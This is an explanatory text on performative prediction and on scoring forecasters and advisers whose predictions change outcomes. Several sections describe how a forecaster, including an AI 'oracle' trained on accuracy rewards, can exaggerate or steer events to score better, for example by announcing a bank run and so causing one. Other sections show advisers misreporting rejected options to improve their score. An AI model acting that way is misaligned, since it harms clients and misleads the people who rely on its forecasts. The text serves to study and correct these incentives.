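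The optimum is much easier to find when the performative risk is bowl-shaped, because going downhill from any starting point then leads to the lowest value. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk has this shape when ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, provided that the loss meets the earlier conditions and the distribution map satisfies mixture dominance. Mixture dominance means that, for any two models and a third whose parameters lie between theirs, any fixed model's average loss is no higher on the third model's data than on a blend of the data from the other two. Yes-or-no outcomes meet this condition if the probability of a yes changes linearly with θ, as in the charity example.

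For some kinds of reaction, the performative risk is bowl-shaped no matter how strong the reaction is. One example is an election in which the forecast margin affects turnout, and the actual margin shifts in proportion to the model's parameters. In another example, a quantity has a fixed average but varies more when the forecast is higher. If the average is 100 and the standard deviation is half the forecast, the stable forecast is 100, with an average squared error of 2,500. The optimal forecast is 80. It is 20 below the average, but it lowers the standard deviation from 50 to 40, which reduces the average squared error to 2,000.

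### Searching for the lowest error

Retraining does not help find the optimal model, because it reacts to changes in the data only after they happen. The charity's forecaster could run an experiment instead. Publishing forecasts of 0.2 for some appeals and 0.8 for others would produce success rates of about 44% and 68%. If the success rate changes linearly with the forecast, the slope is 0.24/0.6 = 0.4, and the forecaster can calculate the optimum of 0.8 without further trials.

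Miller and colleagues turn this idea into a two-stage method. In the first stage, the company deploys a series of randomly chosen models and estimates how the data shift with θ. In the second, it uses the estimate to predict the data any other model would produce, and picks the model with the lowest predicted error. The method requires knowing the general form of the reaction, for example that it is proportional to θ.

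A derivative-free method does not need a description of the distribution map. The company deploys slightly altered versions of its current model, sees which have lower errors, and changes the model in that direction. The performative risk should be bowl-shaped, or the search may get stuck at a point that is only the lowest locally. The method also needs far more data. For a model with d parameters, the number of cases needed grows roughly with d², compared with d for the two-stage method when the data and the model have a similar number of dimensions.

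Miller and colleagues compared the methods on the credit simulator. When the simulated applicants reacted weakly, both the two-stage and derivative-free methods found more accurate models than two forms of retraining. The two-stage method needed a few thousand cases, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. When applicants reacted very strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy and the derivative-free method failed. But the applicants' reactions had exactly the form that the two-stage method assumes, so the test could not show how well the method works when that assumption is wrong.

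When the risk is not bowl-shaped, a company has to explore more widely, but it can rule out many models without deploying them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method for this that needs only a limit on sensitivity. Suppose the charity's forecaster has published only 0.6 and seen 60% of appeals succeed. On those appeals, a forecast of 0.1 would have had an error of 0.49. Publishing 0.1 would change the outcomes, but if ε is at most 0.4, this could lower the error by no more than 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The error would still be at least 0.29, worse than the current 0.24, so the forecaster doesn't need to try 0.1. A forecast of 0.8 would have had an error of 0.28 on the same appeals, and the change in outcomes could lower that to 0.20. Since that is below 0.24, the forecaster has to publish 0.8 to find out whether it is better.

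Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, classify methods by how much knowledge of the distribution map they require. At the lowest level, the company can only deploy models and wait for data. At the second, it has a simulator that supplies unlimited data but whose workings are hidden. At the third, it has a mathematical model of how people's data change in response to θ, and at the top, it has a full model of the data's probabilities. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider plain retraining practical only with simulated data that is easy to generate, since each round requires a new deployment and many new cases. A company that fits its own model of the reaction risks errors from having too little data and from assuming the wrong form for the model, and more data cannot fix the second kind.

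The search is easier if a prediction can change only the outcome of the person it concerns. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is low, and has enough staff that helping one student doesn't reduce the help available to others. For each type of student, an analyst can estimate the graduation rate that follows each possible prediction, then choose the prediction with the lowest expected error. But if a single model made all the past predictions, similar students all received the same one, so the analyst cannot tell from the records what graduation rate would have followed a different prediction.

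Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. To build one, researchers would have to deploy many models on real people, which could be very expensive or unethical, and the dataset would cover only those models. Most experiments therefore take a real dataset and add an invented reaction by people to the model. These experiments can show that a method works if people react in the assumed way, but they provide no evidence that people do.

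The basic framework also assumes that people finish reacting to a model before the next round of retraining, and that earlier models no longer affect them. This is reasonable for traffic, which adjusts to new route recommendations within hours. But borrowers may take years to learn how a lender's model works, and the lender may have replaced it by then.

### Learning from people who react

Companies often test a model on a small group before releasing it widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well such a test predicts the model's later error if the test group, the wider population or both react to the predictions. In one example, a company tests a routing app in San Francisco and then releases it across the Bay Area.

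In the worst case, San Francisco drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, so the test data confirm the model, but drivers elsewhere do the opposite of what it predicts, and the predictions fail after release. The test is then misleading even with a very large number of drivers.

Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the gap between a model's error in testing and its error after release. The limits depend partly on the share of the test group that changes in response to the predictions. More test cases reduce ordinary sampling error, but the part of the limit that comes from people's reactions shrinks only if a smaller share of them react. Retraining on the changed sample loosens the limits, and if reactions are strong enough, they loosen exponentially with the number of rounds. The first model, trained before anyone reacted, therefore has the tightest limit. The later data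 still help to estimate how many people will react after release.

German employment records from 1975 to 2017 illustrate the results. The data are a 2% sample of the labor market, with more than 60 million rows, and the task is to predict which job seekers will stay unemployed. Job centers can use such predictions to decide who receives training, and effective training makes a prediction of long unemployment less likely to come true.

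The first calculation used 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. Rodemann and colleagues calculated with 95% confidence that the model's error on the whole population would exceed its error on the sample by no more than 0.3. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of this 0.3, and changes in people's features for 0.29. The error is measured in logistic loss, and a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69, so the guarantee is weak even though few people changed.

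In a second calculation, on 41,585 people, Rodemann and colleagues simulated training for the job seekers with the highest predicted risk, varying the share trained from 1% to 50%, and assumed that training always led to a job. The guarantee weakened as more people received training. They conclude that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

The calculations show only that an upper limit on the error grew, and the actual error may have stayed well below it. Rodemann and colleagues also call the exercise an illustration, since a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. Even if the trade-off is real, an employment agency might accept less reliable predictions in return for more people in work.

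### Learning, steering and power

When a company replaces one model with another, the change in performative risk has two parts. The learning part is the change in error on the data that the old model produced. The steering part is the further change that occurs because the new model alters the data. For a move from θ to θ′,

PR(θ′) − PR(θ) = [Risk(θ′, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(θ))] + [Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))].

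Suppose the charity's forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If donors did not react, the error would rise from 0.24 to 0.28, so the learning part is +0.04. The extra donations then bring the error down to 0.232, so the steering part is −0.048 and accounts for the whole improvement from 0.24.

A forecaster's ability to steer outcomes depends on how many people act on its forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that Morgenstern already distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones. A navigation service with millions of users can change traffic patterns, and a rival that took some of those users would have a smaller effect.

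Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this influence. For each action that a firm could take, such as updating its model, compare each participant's data with what they would have been without the action, and average the differences. The firm's performative power is the largest average that any of its available actions could produce:

performative power = max over actions a of the average over participants u of distance(z(u), z_a(u)),

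where z(u) stands for participant u's data without the action and z_a(u) for the data with it. The definition thus relies on a counterfactual baseline, and researchers have since tried to measure it in online search.

A firm with little performative power cannot do much better than it would by ordinary learning from the data it observes. In the charity example, if a second forecaster wins half of the audience and publishes 0.6, the real chance becomes 0.48 + 0.2 × the first forecaster's number. The first forecaster's optimal forecast then falls from 0.8 to about 0.63, and the gain from steering falls from 0.008 to less than 0.001.

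*Performative Power* analyzes a market in which participants can change their own features to get a better result from a firm's model. The firm's power depends on how much effort or money they are willing to put into those changes. A monopoly can have a lot of power, but competition can reduce it to zero if two firms offer perfect substitutes. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner suggest that the measure could inform antitrust cases because, unlike traditional measures of market power, it directly tracks what a firm can do to its users.

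### Low error and good outcomes

Performative risk measures only prediction error, so a model that minimizes it can make people worse off. Suppose the charity's real chance of success were slightly lower, at 0.24 + 0.4 × forecast. The stable forecast would be 0.4, and the forecast with the lowest error would be 0.2. Publishing 0.2 instead of 0.4 would discourage donors and cut the chance of success from 40% to 32%. The error would fall by the same amount as in the original example, where steering helped the charity.

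Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a lender may want a model that predicts defaults accurately and also leads to few of them. They suggest adding a penalty for undesirable data, such as a high default rate, to the quantity the lender minimizes. For suitable penalties, the performative risk keeps its bowl shape, so the lender can still find the optimum.

Such a penalty has no effect on retraining. The penalty depends only on the data, which retraining holds fixed while comparing models, so it adds the same amount to every model's score. A lender that only retrains will end up with the same model whether or not it includes the penalty.

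The penalty also widens the gap between the forecast and the actual chance of success. If the original charity's forecaster adds one tenth of the chance of failure to the expected error, the forecast with the lowest total rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the chance of success rises from 68% to 72%. The forecast then overstates that chance by 18 percentage points instead of 12. The stable forecast of 0.6 would be more useful to a donor who wants to know how likely an appeal is to succeed. It has the highest expected error of the three, but it is the only one that matches the actual chance of success.

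## What a forecaster paid for accuracy gains by changing the outcome

So far, the only examples of steering the outcome have come from an engineer searching for the model with the lowest error. Steering can also happen when the forecaster is a person or an AI system that is rewarded for accuracy, knows how people will react, and publishes whatever number will earn the largest reward.

In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) recalled his 1956 work on how to pay forecasters. A client pays a weatherman based on the probabilities he announces and the weather that follows, and wants a payment rule that leads the weatherman to announce the probabilities he really believes. As Boeken and colleagues note, McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the client nor the forecaster could influence the predicted event, and most later work has kept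 that assumption.

Oesterheld and colleagues had AI in mind when they dropped the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Some researchers have proposed building an "oracle AI", which would make forecasts without pursuing goals of its own, as a safer alternative to systems that act. Payment rules like McCarthy's could serve as its training objective.

### Why honesty pays when forecasts change nothing

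Some natural payment rules reward lying. Suppose a client pays a weatherman $100 times the probability he gave to what happened. If he believes the chance of rain is 70%, he expects to earn $58 by announcing 70% and $70 by announcing 100%.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Two strictly proper rules are in wide use:

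- The quadratic score is the squared error with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.
- The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A 70% forecast of rain scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it stays dry. Giving 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. With the sign reversed, this is the error that developers minimize when they train large language models to predict text.

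Under the quadratic score, if the real chance f is the same whatever forecast p the forecaster announces, the forecast affects only the inaccuracy (f − p)², which is smallest when p = f.

The expected logarithmic score is f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p). With f fixed, its slope in p is

f/p − (1 − f)/(1 − p),

which is positive below p = f and negative above it, so honesty is again best.

Both proofs hold f fixed while p varies. If f depends on p, the unpredictability f(1 − f) changes with the forecast, and the slope of the logarithmic score gains an extra term, f′(p) × [ln p − ln(1 − p)]. The bracket is the forecaster's stake in the outcome, which is its score if the event happens minus its score if the event doesn't.

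### Two pressures on the report

Squared error also gives a forecaster a stake in the outcome. When the charity's forecaster publishes 0.6, the squared error will be 0.16 if the appeal succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, so the forecaster is better off if it succeeds.

Suppose the forecaster now raises the forecast to 0.61, which raises the real chance to 0.604. The gap between them adds only 0.00004 to the expected error, because the gap is small and the formula squares it. The outcome has also become more predictable, which takes off 0.0008, over twenty times as much. More exaggeration keeps paying until the pressure toward accuracy balances the pressure toward a predictable outcome. For squared error, unless the best report is 0 or 1, this happens where

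p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½).

For the charity, both sides equal 0.12 at the optimum of 0.8.

Switching to another strictly proper rule does not solve the problem in general. Gneiting and Raftery show that behind every such rule there is a strictly convex curve G, which gives an honest forecaster's expected score for each real chance. (For the quadratic score, the curve is −f(1 − f), a U shape with its lowest point at ½.) A forecaster who reports p when the real chance is f can expect to score

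G(p) + G′(p) × (f − p),

which is the height at f of the straight line that touches the curve at p. Such a line never rises above the curve, so if f is fixed, the best report is p = f. But a strictly convex curve cannot be level, so even an honest forecaster scores better at some real chances than at others.

Oesterheld and colleagues use this fact to prove that honesty can fail under any strictly proper rule. For any forecast between 0 and 1, such as 0.6, there is a response function that makes it the only correct forecast while some other report scores better. If every forecast came exactly true, all forecasts would be correct, and because the curve isn't level, at least one would score better than 0.6. Pulling every real chance very slightly toward 0.6 then makes 0.6 the only correct forecast but barely changes the expected scores, so the other report still scores better.

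They also prove that such cases are typical in a mathematical sense. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a broad enough family, the probability is zero that the best report is both correct and strictly between 0 and 1. A correct report in that range can be best only if the response is exactly flat at that point or the forecaster has no stake in the outcome, and a random curve almost never satisfies either condition.

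This theorem is weaker than it sounds. Exactly flat responses have probability zero in these families, but they are common in practice. For example, a forecast of rain doesn't change whether it rains. The theorem also doesn't quantify the best report's inaccuracy, which may be too small to matter.

### The bank run

In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank with three correct forecasts, the real chance of a run is

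f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The table compares the correct forecasts with some incorrect ones:

| Forecast p | Real chance f | Unpredictability f(1 − f) | Inaccuracy (f − p)² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.003 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
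| 0.9 (correct) | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.054 |

The correct forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, even though the bank is probably safe after the first and probably ruined after the second. Announcing a certain run has a lower expected error than either, because it is only slightly inaccurate and makes the outcome much easier to predict. A forecaster that minimizes squared error will therefore announce a certain run and cause one about 95% of the time, even though it could have announced 10% and been correct.

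The scoring rule doesn't inherently favor runs. If the middle correct forecast were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the table would be reversed, and the forecaster would score best by reporting that a run was impossible.

Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster would never report a 100% chance of a run, because that report would carry a 5.4% chance of an infinite penalty. The best report is still about 97%, which produces a run about 94% of the time.

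Under a strictly proper rule, 60% is never the best of the three correct forecasts. G is convex and 60% lies between the other two, so at least one of them must score better. The choice between 10% and 90% depends on the rule, and a client can influence it, for example by adding a fine of 0.1 whenever a run happens. The fine depends only on the outcome, so the rule remains strictly proper, and a forecaster without influence would still be honest. With the fine, this forecaster's best report is about 3%, which leaves the real chance of a run at about 8%. But the client has to know in advance which outcome is better, and the forecaster still chooses its report partly for its effect on the outcome.

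### How large the exaggeration can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how inaccurate the best report can be. Let L be the steepest slope of the response function. For a yes-or-no event under squared error,

distance between the best report and the real chance it produces ≤ L/2,

and if L is below 1,

distance between the best report and the correct forecast ≤ L/(2(1 − L)).

For the charity, L is 0.4, so the limits are 0.2 and 0.33, while the actual distances are 0.12 and 0.2. A slightly more popular charity, with the same L but two thirds as its only correct forecast, would reach both limits. The best report would then be certain success, and 80% of appeals would succeed. Under the logarithmic score, the first limit is lower, at about 0.22 × L.

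In simulations with straight-line responses, the worst cases reached these limits for every slope up to 0.5. At steeper slopes, the inaccuracy fell again because the real chance follows the forecast more closely and the forecaster cannot exaggerate beyond 100%.

For yes-or-no events, a client who knows an upper limit on L can make the inaccuracy as small as desired by choosing an unusual scoring rule. One family has a curve G whose slope at p is e^(Kp), where K is a number the client chooses. The inaccuracy of the best report is then at most L/K. With K = 40, the charity's forecaster can gain by exaggerating only up to the point where the forecast is one percentage point too high:

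| Scoring rule | Best report for the charity | Real chance | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Logarithmic | 73% | 65% | 8 points |
| Exponential, K = 40 | 61.7% | 60.7% | 1 point |

The drawback is very uneven stakes. With K = 40, a small misreport reduces the forecaster's reward about 500 million times as much when the real chance is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another, and that an AI trained this way might predict badly where the stakes are low. They prove that every rule offering such a guarantee has this defect.

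With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small for every response function of a given steepness. The extra outcomes let the forecaster move probability between them along a path on which honest forecasts would all score the same, so misreporting lowers its expected score only slightly. People's reaction to the misreport can meanwhile shift the real probabilities toward a more predictable mix. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to construct a response with this effect for any proper rule. But the minimum inaccuracy they prove is low, about 0.013 times the slope when influence is weak, so the theorem alone does not show that the problem is serious.

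To find typical values, forecasts over five outcomes were simulated with 1,000 random straight-line response functions, and 948 runs finished in time. Under the quadratic score, the distance between the best report and the real probabilities had a mean of 0.10 and a median of 0.076. A distance of 0.10 is equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The best report was 0.15 from the correct forecast on average.

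Inaccuracy correlated somewhat more with how lopsided the correct forecast was (0.41) than with how strongly the forecaster influenced events (0.31). This makes sense because a forecaster has little stake in the outcome when all outcomes are about equally likely. The random functions gave the forecaster a lot of influence, since announcing one outcome as certain led to a completely different set of probabilities from announcing another. The averages therefore don't apply to forecasters whose audiences mostly ignore them.

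### Fines, salaries and payment for accuracy alone

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied whether audits could deter exaggeration. In Chan's "drift" model, the event has an underlying chance p₀, and the forecast pulls the real chance part of the way toward itself:

real chance = αp + (1 − α)p₀.

The charity fits this model with p₀ = 0.6 and α = 0.4. An auditor fines the forecaster for straying from p₀. If the expected fine is m times the squared gap between p and p₀, and the forecaster also pays for squared error, the best report is

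p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1)/(2m + 2 − 4α),

provided that the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. For the charity, this gives 80% without fines, 63.3% with m = 1 and 60.8% with m = 5. It never quite reaches 60%, because a very small exaggeration costs almost nothing in fines, just as it costs almost nothing in accuracy. Chan proves that fines of this kind cannot make p₀ the best report under any strictly proper rule, unless p₀ is 0, ½ or 1.

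Chan's "reversion" model covers cases in which confident forecasts make the outcome less certain. If a forecaster calls an election nearly certain, for example, the favorite's supporters may stay at home. The forecaster therefore understates the favorite's chances to keep the result predictable, rather than exaggerating as in the drift model. Chan compared three strictly proper scoring rules and found that none produced the most honest forecasts in every case, so a client who doesn't know how people will react can't easily choose among them.

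Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens, so that only the audit gives the forecaster a reason to prefer one report over another. For a human expert, this amounts to a salary with a penalty for misreporting. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and that the audit requires some knowledge of p₀. A fixed payment also gives the forecaster no reason to learn more about the event.

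The proposal also has a problem in the reversion model, where p₀ is usually not a correct forecast. If p₀ is 80%, publishing 80% lowers the real chance to 69%. The correct forecast is about 73%, but the audit would penalize a forecaster for publishing it.

Boeken and colleagues suggest a way to charge for inaccuracy without knowing the real chance. Suppose a forecaster publishes the same forecast p for n similar cases, and the event happens in a share s of them. The client charges

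(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, the second term removes the part of the gap due to chance, so the expected charge is exactly (f − p)². The forecaster no longer gains from making the outcome predictable. If the charity's forecaster publishes 0.8 for 100 appeals and 68 succeed, the charge is 0.0144 − 0.0022 = 0.0122. The expected charge for publishing 0.6 is zero.

This method needs at least two comparable cases, and there may be only one bank. It also removes the incentive to learn which appeals are more likely to succeed, because a forecaster who knew only the average success rate could publish it for every appeal and expect to pay almost nothing. Where several forecasts are correct, as with the bank run, the charge doesn't favor any of them, so the forecaster has no reason to cause a run, but a forecast could still cause one.

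### What the argument assumes about the forecaster

All these results concern the report with the best expected score, and Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the response function. A forecaster who overestimates its influence will increase its expected error by exaggerating. Suppose the charity's forecaster believes that the real chance is 0.36 + 0.4 × forecast, but it is actually 0.54 + 0.1 × forecast. The correct forecast is 0.6 either way. Publishing 0.8 makes the chance 0.62 and the expected error 0.268, compared with 0.24 for publishing 0.6.

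The forecaster must also consider its influence when choosing what to publish. A system that learned only from historical records could not change the recorded outcomes, so it might never consider its influence, even if it understood that people would react to its forecasts.

A calibration check can also detect exaggeration if there are enough similar cases. Someone who collected all the charity forecasts of 80% would find that only 68% of the appeals had succeeded, so a forecaster with a reputation to protect might stay closer to the truth. But the check would not expose a forecaster that chose 90% over 10% for the bank, because either forecast would be correct.

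### When influence is small

Most forecasts have little effect on what they predict. Suppose that a forecast of 90% would be correct, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real chance of the event by 0.05 points. A forecaster paid to minimize squared error then does best by reporting about 92.2%, which raises the real chance to 90.1%. This lowers the expected squared error from 0.09 to about 0.0896.

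The reward for steering therefore shrinks faster than the influence. Halving a weak influence roughly halves the exaggeration, but it cuts both the gain in score and the change in the outcome to about a quarter. A forecaster that learned by trial and error would need more than half a million forecasts of each kind to distinguish a gain of 0.0004 from luck. When influence is weak at every forecast, there is only one correct forecast, so the forecaster cannot choose between a correct forecast that keeps a bank safe and one that ruins it.

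How serious the remaining worry is depends on scale and on how well the forecaster can predict its audience's response. A system that could work out its influence by reasoning would not need half a million trials. If it made a million such forecasts, the shift of a ninth of a percentage point would change about 1,100 outcomes, and an error of two points in each forecast would be easy to overlook.

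A forecast can also have no influence over most of its range and a large influence at a single point, where limits based on the slope do not apply. In the flood example, the forecast changes the risk only at 0.2, the level at which the council puts up its barriers. Publishing just under 0.2 gives an expected squared error of about 0.22, while publishing exactly 0.2 gives 0.10, the lowest possible. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing twice the real risk, and the street floods a third as often as it would without the barriers. Jumps like this are common when a forecast leads someone to switch from one action to another.

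## How an adviser can earn credit by making its advice come true

When the charity's forecaster exaggerates, the client checks the exaggerated number against the results, which limits how much the forecaster can gain by exaggerating. An adviser who helps a client choose between options can avoid this check by misdescribing the option that the client then rejects, because the client never sees how that option would have turned out.

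*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) gives an example that later papers reuse. A client must choose between two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. Only the adviser knows these figures. The client asks the adviser to forecast each option's chance of success, takes the option with the higher forecast, and scores the adviser on the accuracy of that forecast. Othman and Sandholm used the logarithmic score, and Boeken and colleagues later adapted the example to squared error.

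If the adviser honestly reports 50% and 25%, the client takes the better option and the adviser's expected squared error is 0.25. If the adviser reports 20% and 25%, the client takes the worse option and the expected error is 0.19. The lie halves the client's chance of success and improves the adviser's score. A calibration check would not detect the lie, because the forecast for the option the client tried is correct.

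Boeken and colleagues also describe a highway, Route A, where traffic jams are hard to predict. A forecaster who falsely predicts a terrible jam there sends drivers to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. The forecaster then scores well for its predictions about Route B, and nobody finds out what traffic on Route A would have been like if drivers had used it.

Adding more experts doesn't necessarily help. In a decision market, experts take turns revising a shared set of forecasts, one for each option. The client then chooses an option and pays each expert for improving the forecast for that option. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's current forecasts are a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last expert agrees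 about wind but knows that the chance for solar is really 1/3.

If the expert corrects only the forecast for solar, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. The company has to invest in solar for the expert to earn anything for showing that solar is a poor investment. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company does invest in solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point.

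### Why another scoring rule does not help

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves the problem for a client who always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so a client can use it without saying how much each outcome is worth. With two outcomes, an honest forecaster's expected score under a strictly proper rule is a strictly convex function of the chance of success, and symmetry puts its lowest point at 50%. The adviser therefore scores better on an option that succeeds 25% of the time than on one that succeeds 50%, and can make the client take the worse option by falsely forecasting less than 25% for the better one.

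A rule that favors success can avoid this. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) restates Othman and Sandholm's own solution, which is equivalent to paying a bonus of 1 for success and subtracting the squared error of the forecast. An honest adviser then expects to earn f² from an option that succeeds with probability f, which is 0.25 for the better option and 0.06 for the worse one. The adviser now does best if the client takes the better option, and it has a reason to state that option's chance of success correctly. But it would lose nothing by reporting the worse option's chance as 10% instead of the true 25%. If the client never chooses at random, no payment rule can make honesty about every option the adviser's only best policy.

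These results assume that the client takes the option that looks better. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the client might choose in some other way, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee an honest forecast even for the option that the client takes. Suppose a manufacturer's current supplier misses half of its deadlines. The manufacturer will switch only to a supplier that is forecast to miss 5% or less, and the best alternative misses 10%. If the adviser forecasts honestly, the manufacturer keeps the old supplier and the adviser's expected error is 0.25. If the adviser reports 5% for the new supplier, the manufacturer switches and the expected error falls to 0.09. The lie also helps the manufacturer here, but it would improve the adviser's score just as much if switching were a mistake.

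### Credit for accuracy and credit for value

Success is a poor measure of advice if some successes are worth more than others. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 95% chance. If it succeeds, plan A is worth 100 to the client and plan B is worth 40, and either plan is worth nothing if it fails. Without advice, the client would average 45.

| Basis for credit | Plan A | Plan B | Plan that earns more credit |
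|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that succeed | 50% | 95% | B |
| Expected squared error of an honest forecast | 0.25 | 0.05 | B |
| Average value to the client | 50 | 38 | A |
| Average value compared with no advice | +5 | −7 | A |

An adviser that aims to make its advice come true will recommend B. Its recommendations will almost always succeed, but its clients will be 7 worse off on average than if they had never asked.

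The last two rows favor the same plan because subtracting 45 from both values doesn't change which is larger. The baseline of 45 matters if the adviser knows only plan B. An adviser paid a share of the value would recommend B and collect its share of 38, although the client would have had 45 without the advice. An adviser paid for the improvement over 45 would say nothing. The baseline also matters when a client compares advisers. An adviser whose clients would have averaged 60 anyway can show better results than one who raised a client from 20 to 50, just as a recommender system can get credit for clicks that would have happened without it.

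### Other ways to gain undeserved credit

An adviser can raise its success rate by sounding confident, because confident advice makes clients persist. Suppose each attempt at a project costs 20, succeeds 30% of the time and pays 50 if it succeeds. Clients who hear that the project might work try once and give up. Clients who hear that it is bound to work try up to four times, and 76% of them succeed. The confident adviser's success rate is more than twice as high, but its clients are worse off. Each attempt loses 5 on average, so they lose about 13 each instead of 5. If a success paid 80, each attempt would gain 4 on average, and the adviser would deserve credit for encouraging its clients but not for predicting their success.

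Advice can also remove the alternatives a client would compare it with. Suppose plan B requires an exclusive contract, and a client who has signed it could earn only 20 by doing something else. A year later, someone who compares the 38 from plan B with this 20 will credit the adviser with a gain of 18, although the advice cost the client 7. To avoid this mistake, the client has to estimate the baseline from the options that were open before the advice. This is harder if every similar client follows the same adviser, because there are no similar clients who went without the advice to compare with.

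Warnings can earn credit for preventing harms that would never have happened. Suppose a breakdown would cost a factory 100, and a precaution against it costs 10:

| Warning | Chance of a breakdown without the precaution | Chance with the precaution | Average benefit of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless | 1% | 1% | −10 |
| Useful | 80% | 1% | +69 |

If the factory heeds both warnings, each will be followed by no breakdown 99% of the time. An adviser who takes credit whenever nothing breaks will therefore get as much credit for the needless warning as for the useful one.

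Scoring warnings as forecasts leads to the opposite mistake, because a good warning then looks like a false alarm. If the adviser announces an 80% chance of a breakdown and the factory prevents it, the expected squared error is 0.63, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The adviser would score better by giving the same warning too late for anyone to act on it, with an expected error of 0.16. Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 forecaster has the same problem.

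A conditional forecast of 80% without the precaution and 1% with it would remove the unfair penalty. But an adviser could give the same two figures for the needless warning, and as long as the factory takes the precaution, its results won't show whether the 80% was right.

### Choosing at random

A client can test every option by sometimes choosing at random. Chen and Kash proved that if every option always has some chance of being chosen, there is a payment rule under which honesty about all of them is the only best policy. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, set out the standard method, in which the client divides the adviser's score by the probability of choosing the option that was in fact chosen. If the client chooses option j with probability φ_j, and the adviser's expected score for that option is s_j, the adviser's overall expected score is

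sum over options of φ_j × (s_j/φ_j) = sum over options of s_j.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser can't gain by changing them. Suppose the client takes the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. For the options that succeed 50% and 25% of the time, honest forecasts have a total expected error of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. If the adviser reports 20% for the better option, the client will probably not try it, but that option's expected error still rises by 0.09 to 0.34, which brings the total to 0.53.

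Choosing at random doesn't give experts a reason to report honestly unless they are also paid correctly. Chen and Kash describe a decision market that chooses at random but doesn't divide an expert's score by the probability of choosing the option that was picked. The forecasts for two options stand at 80% and 70%, and the next expert agrees with both but profits by changing both to 75%. The client can then no longer tell which option is better. Dividing the score by that probability removes the incentive to misreport.

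The obvious drawback is that the client must sometimes take an option it believes is worse. With plans A and B, choosing B 10% of the time would make the result 1.2 worse on average. Chen and colleagues say that the method helps a client understand its choice but doesn't always let it act on that understanding.

The client could choose the worse option only one time in a thousand, but would have to multiply the score by a thousand each time it did. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) notes that small probabilities make rewards vary widely and expose the client to large losses in the worst case. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) adds that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. An AI system in training also needs a very large amount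 of data when some actions are very rare.

Wang and Pfeiffer instead propose scoring the experts against something the client already knows. A company choosing between two product lines might have the result of a small market test of one. It keeps the result secret, asks the experts to forecast it, and pays them for accuracy. Their pay doesn't depend on which product the company launches, so the company can always launch the one that looks best. In simulations with signals that were right two thirds of the time, artificial agents trained this way did about as well as a statistical model that had all the agents' information.

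This works only if the client has a signal that is related to success and that the experts can't influence. A client without one can recruit one of the experts for a share of the profits and use that expert's information as the signal, as long as that expert doesn't collude with the others. The client also has to know how the signal is related to eventual success, because the experts are paid to predict only the signal.

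### Paying the adviser from the client's results

Giving the adviser a share of the proceeds avoids random choices. An adviser that receives 1% of the value expects 0.50 from plan A and 0.38 from plan B, so it will recommend A.

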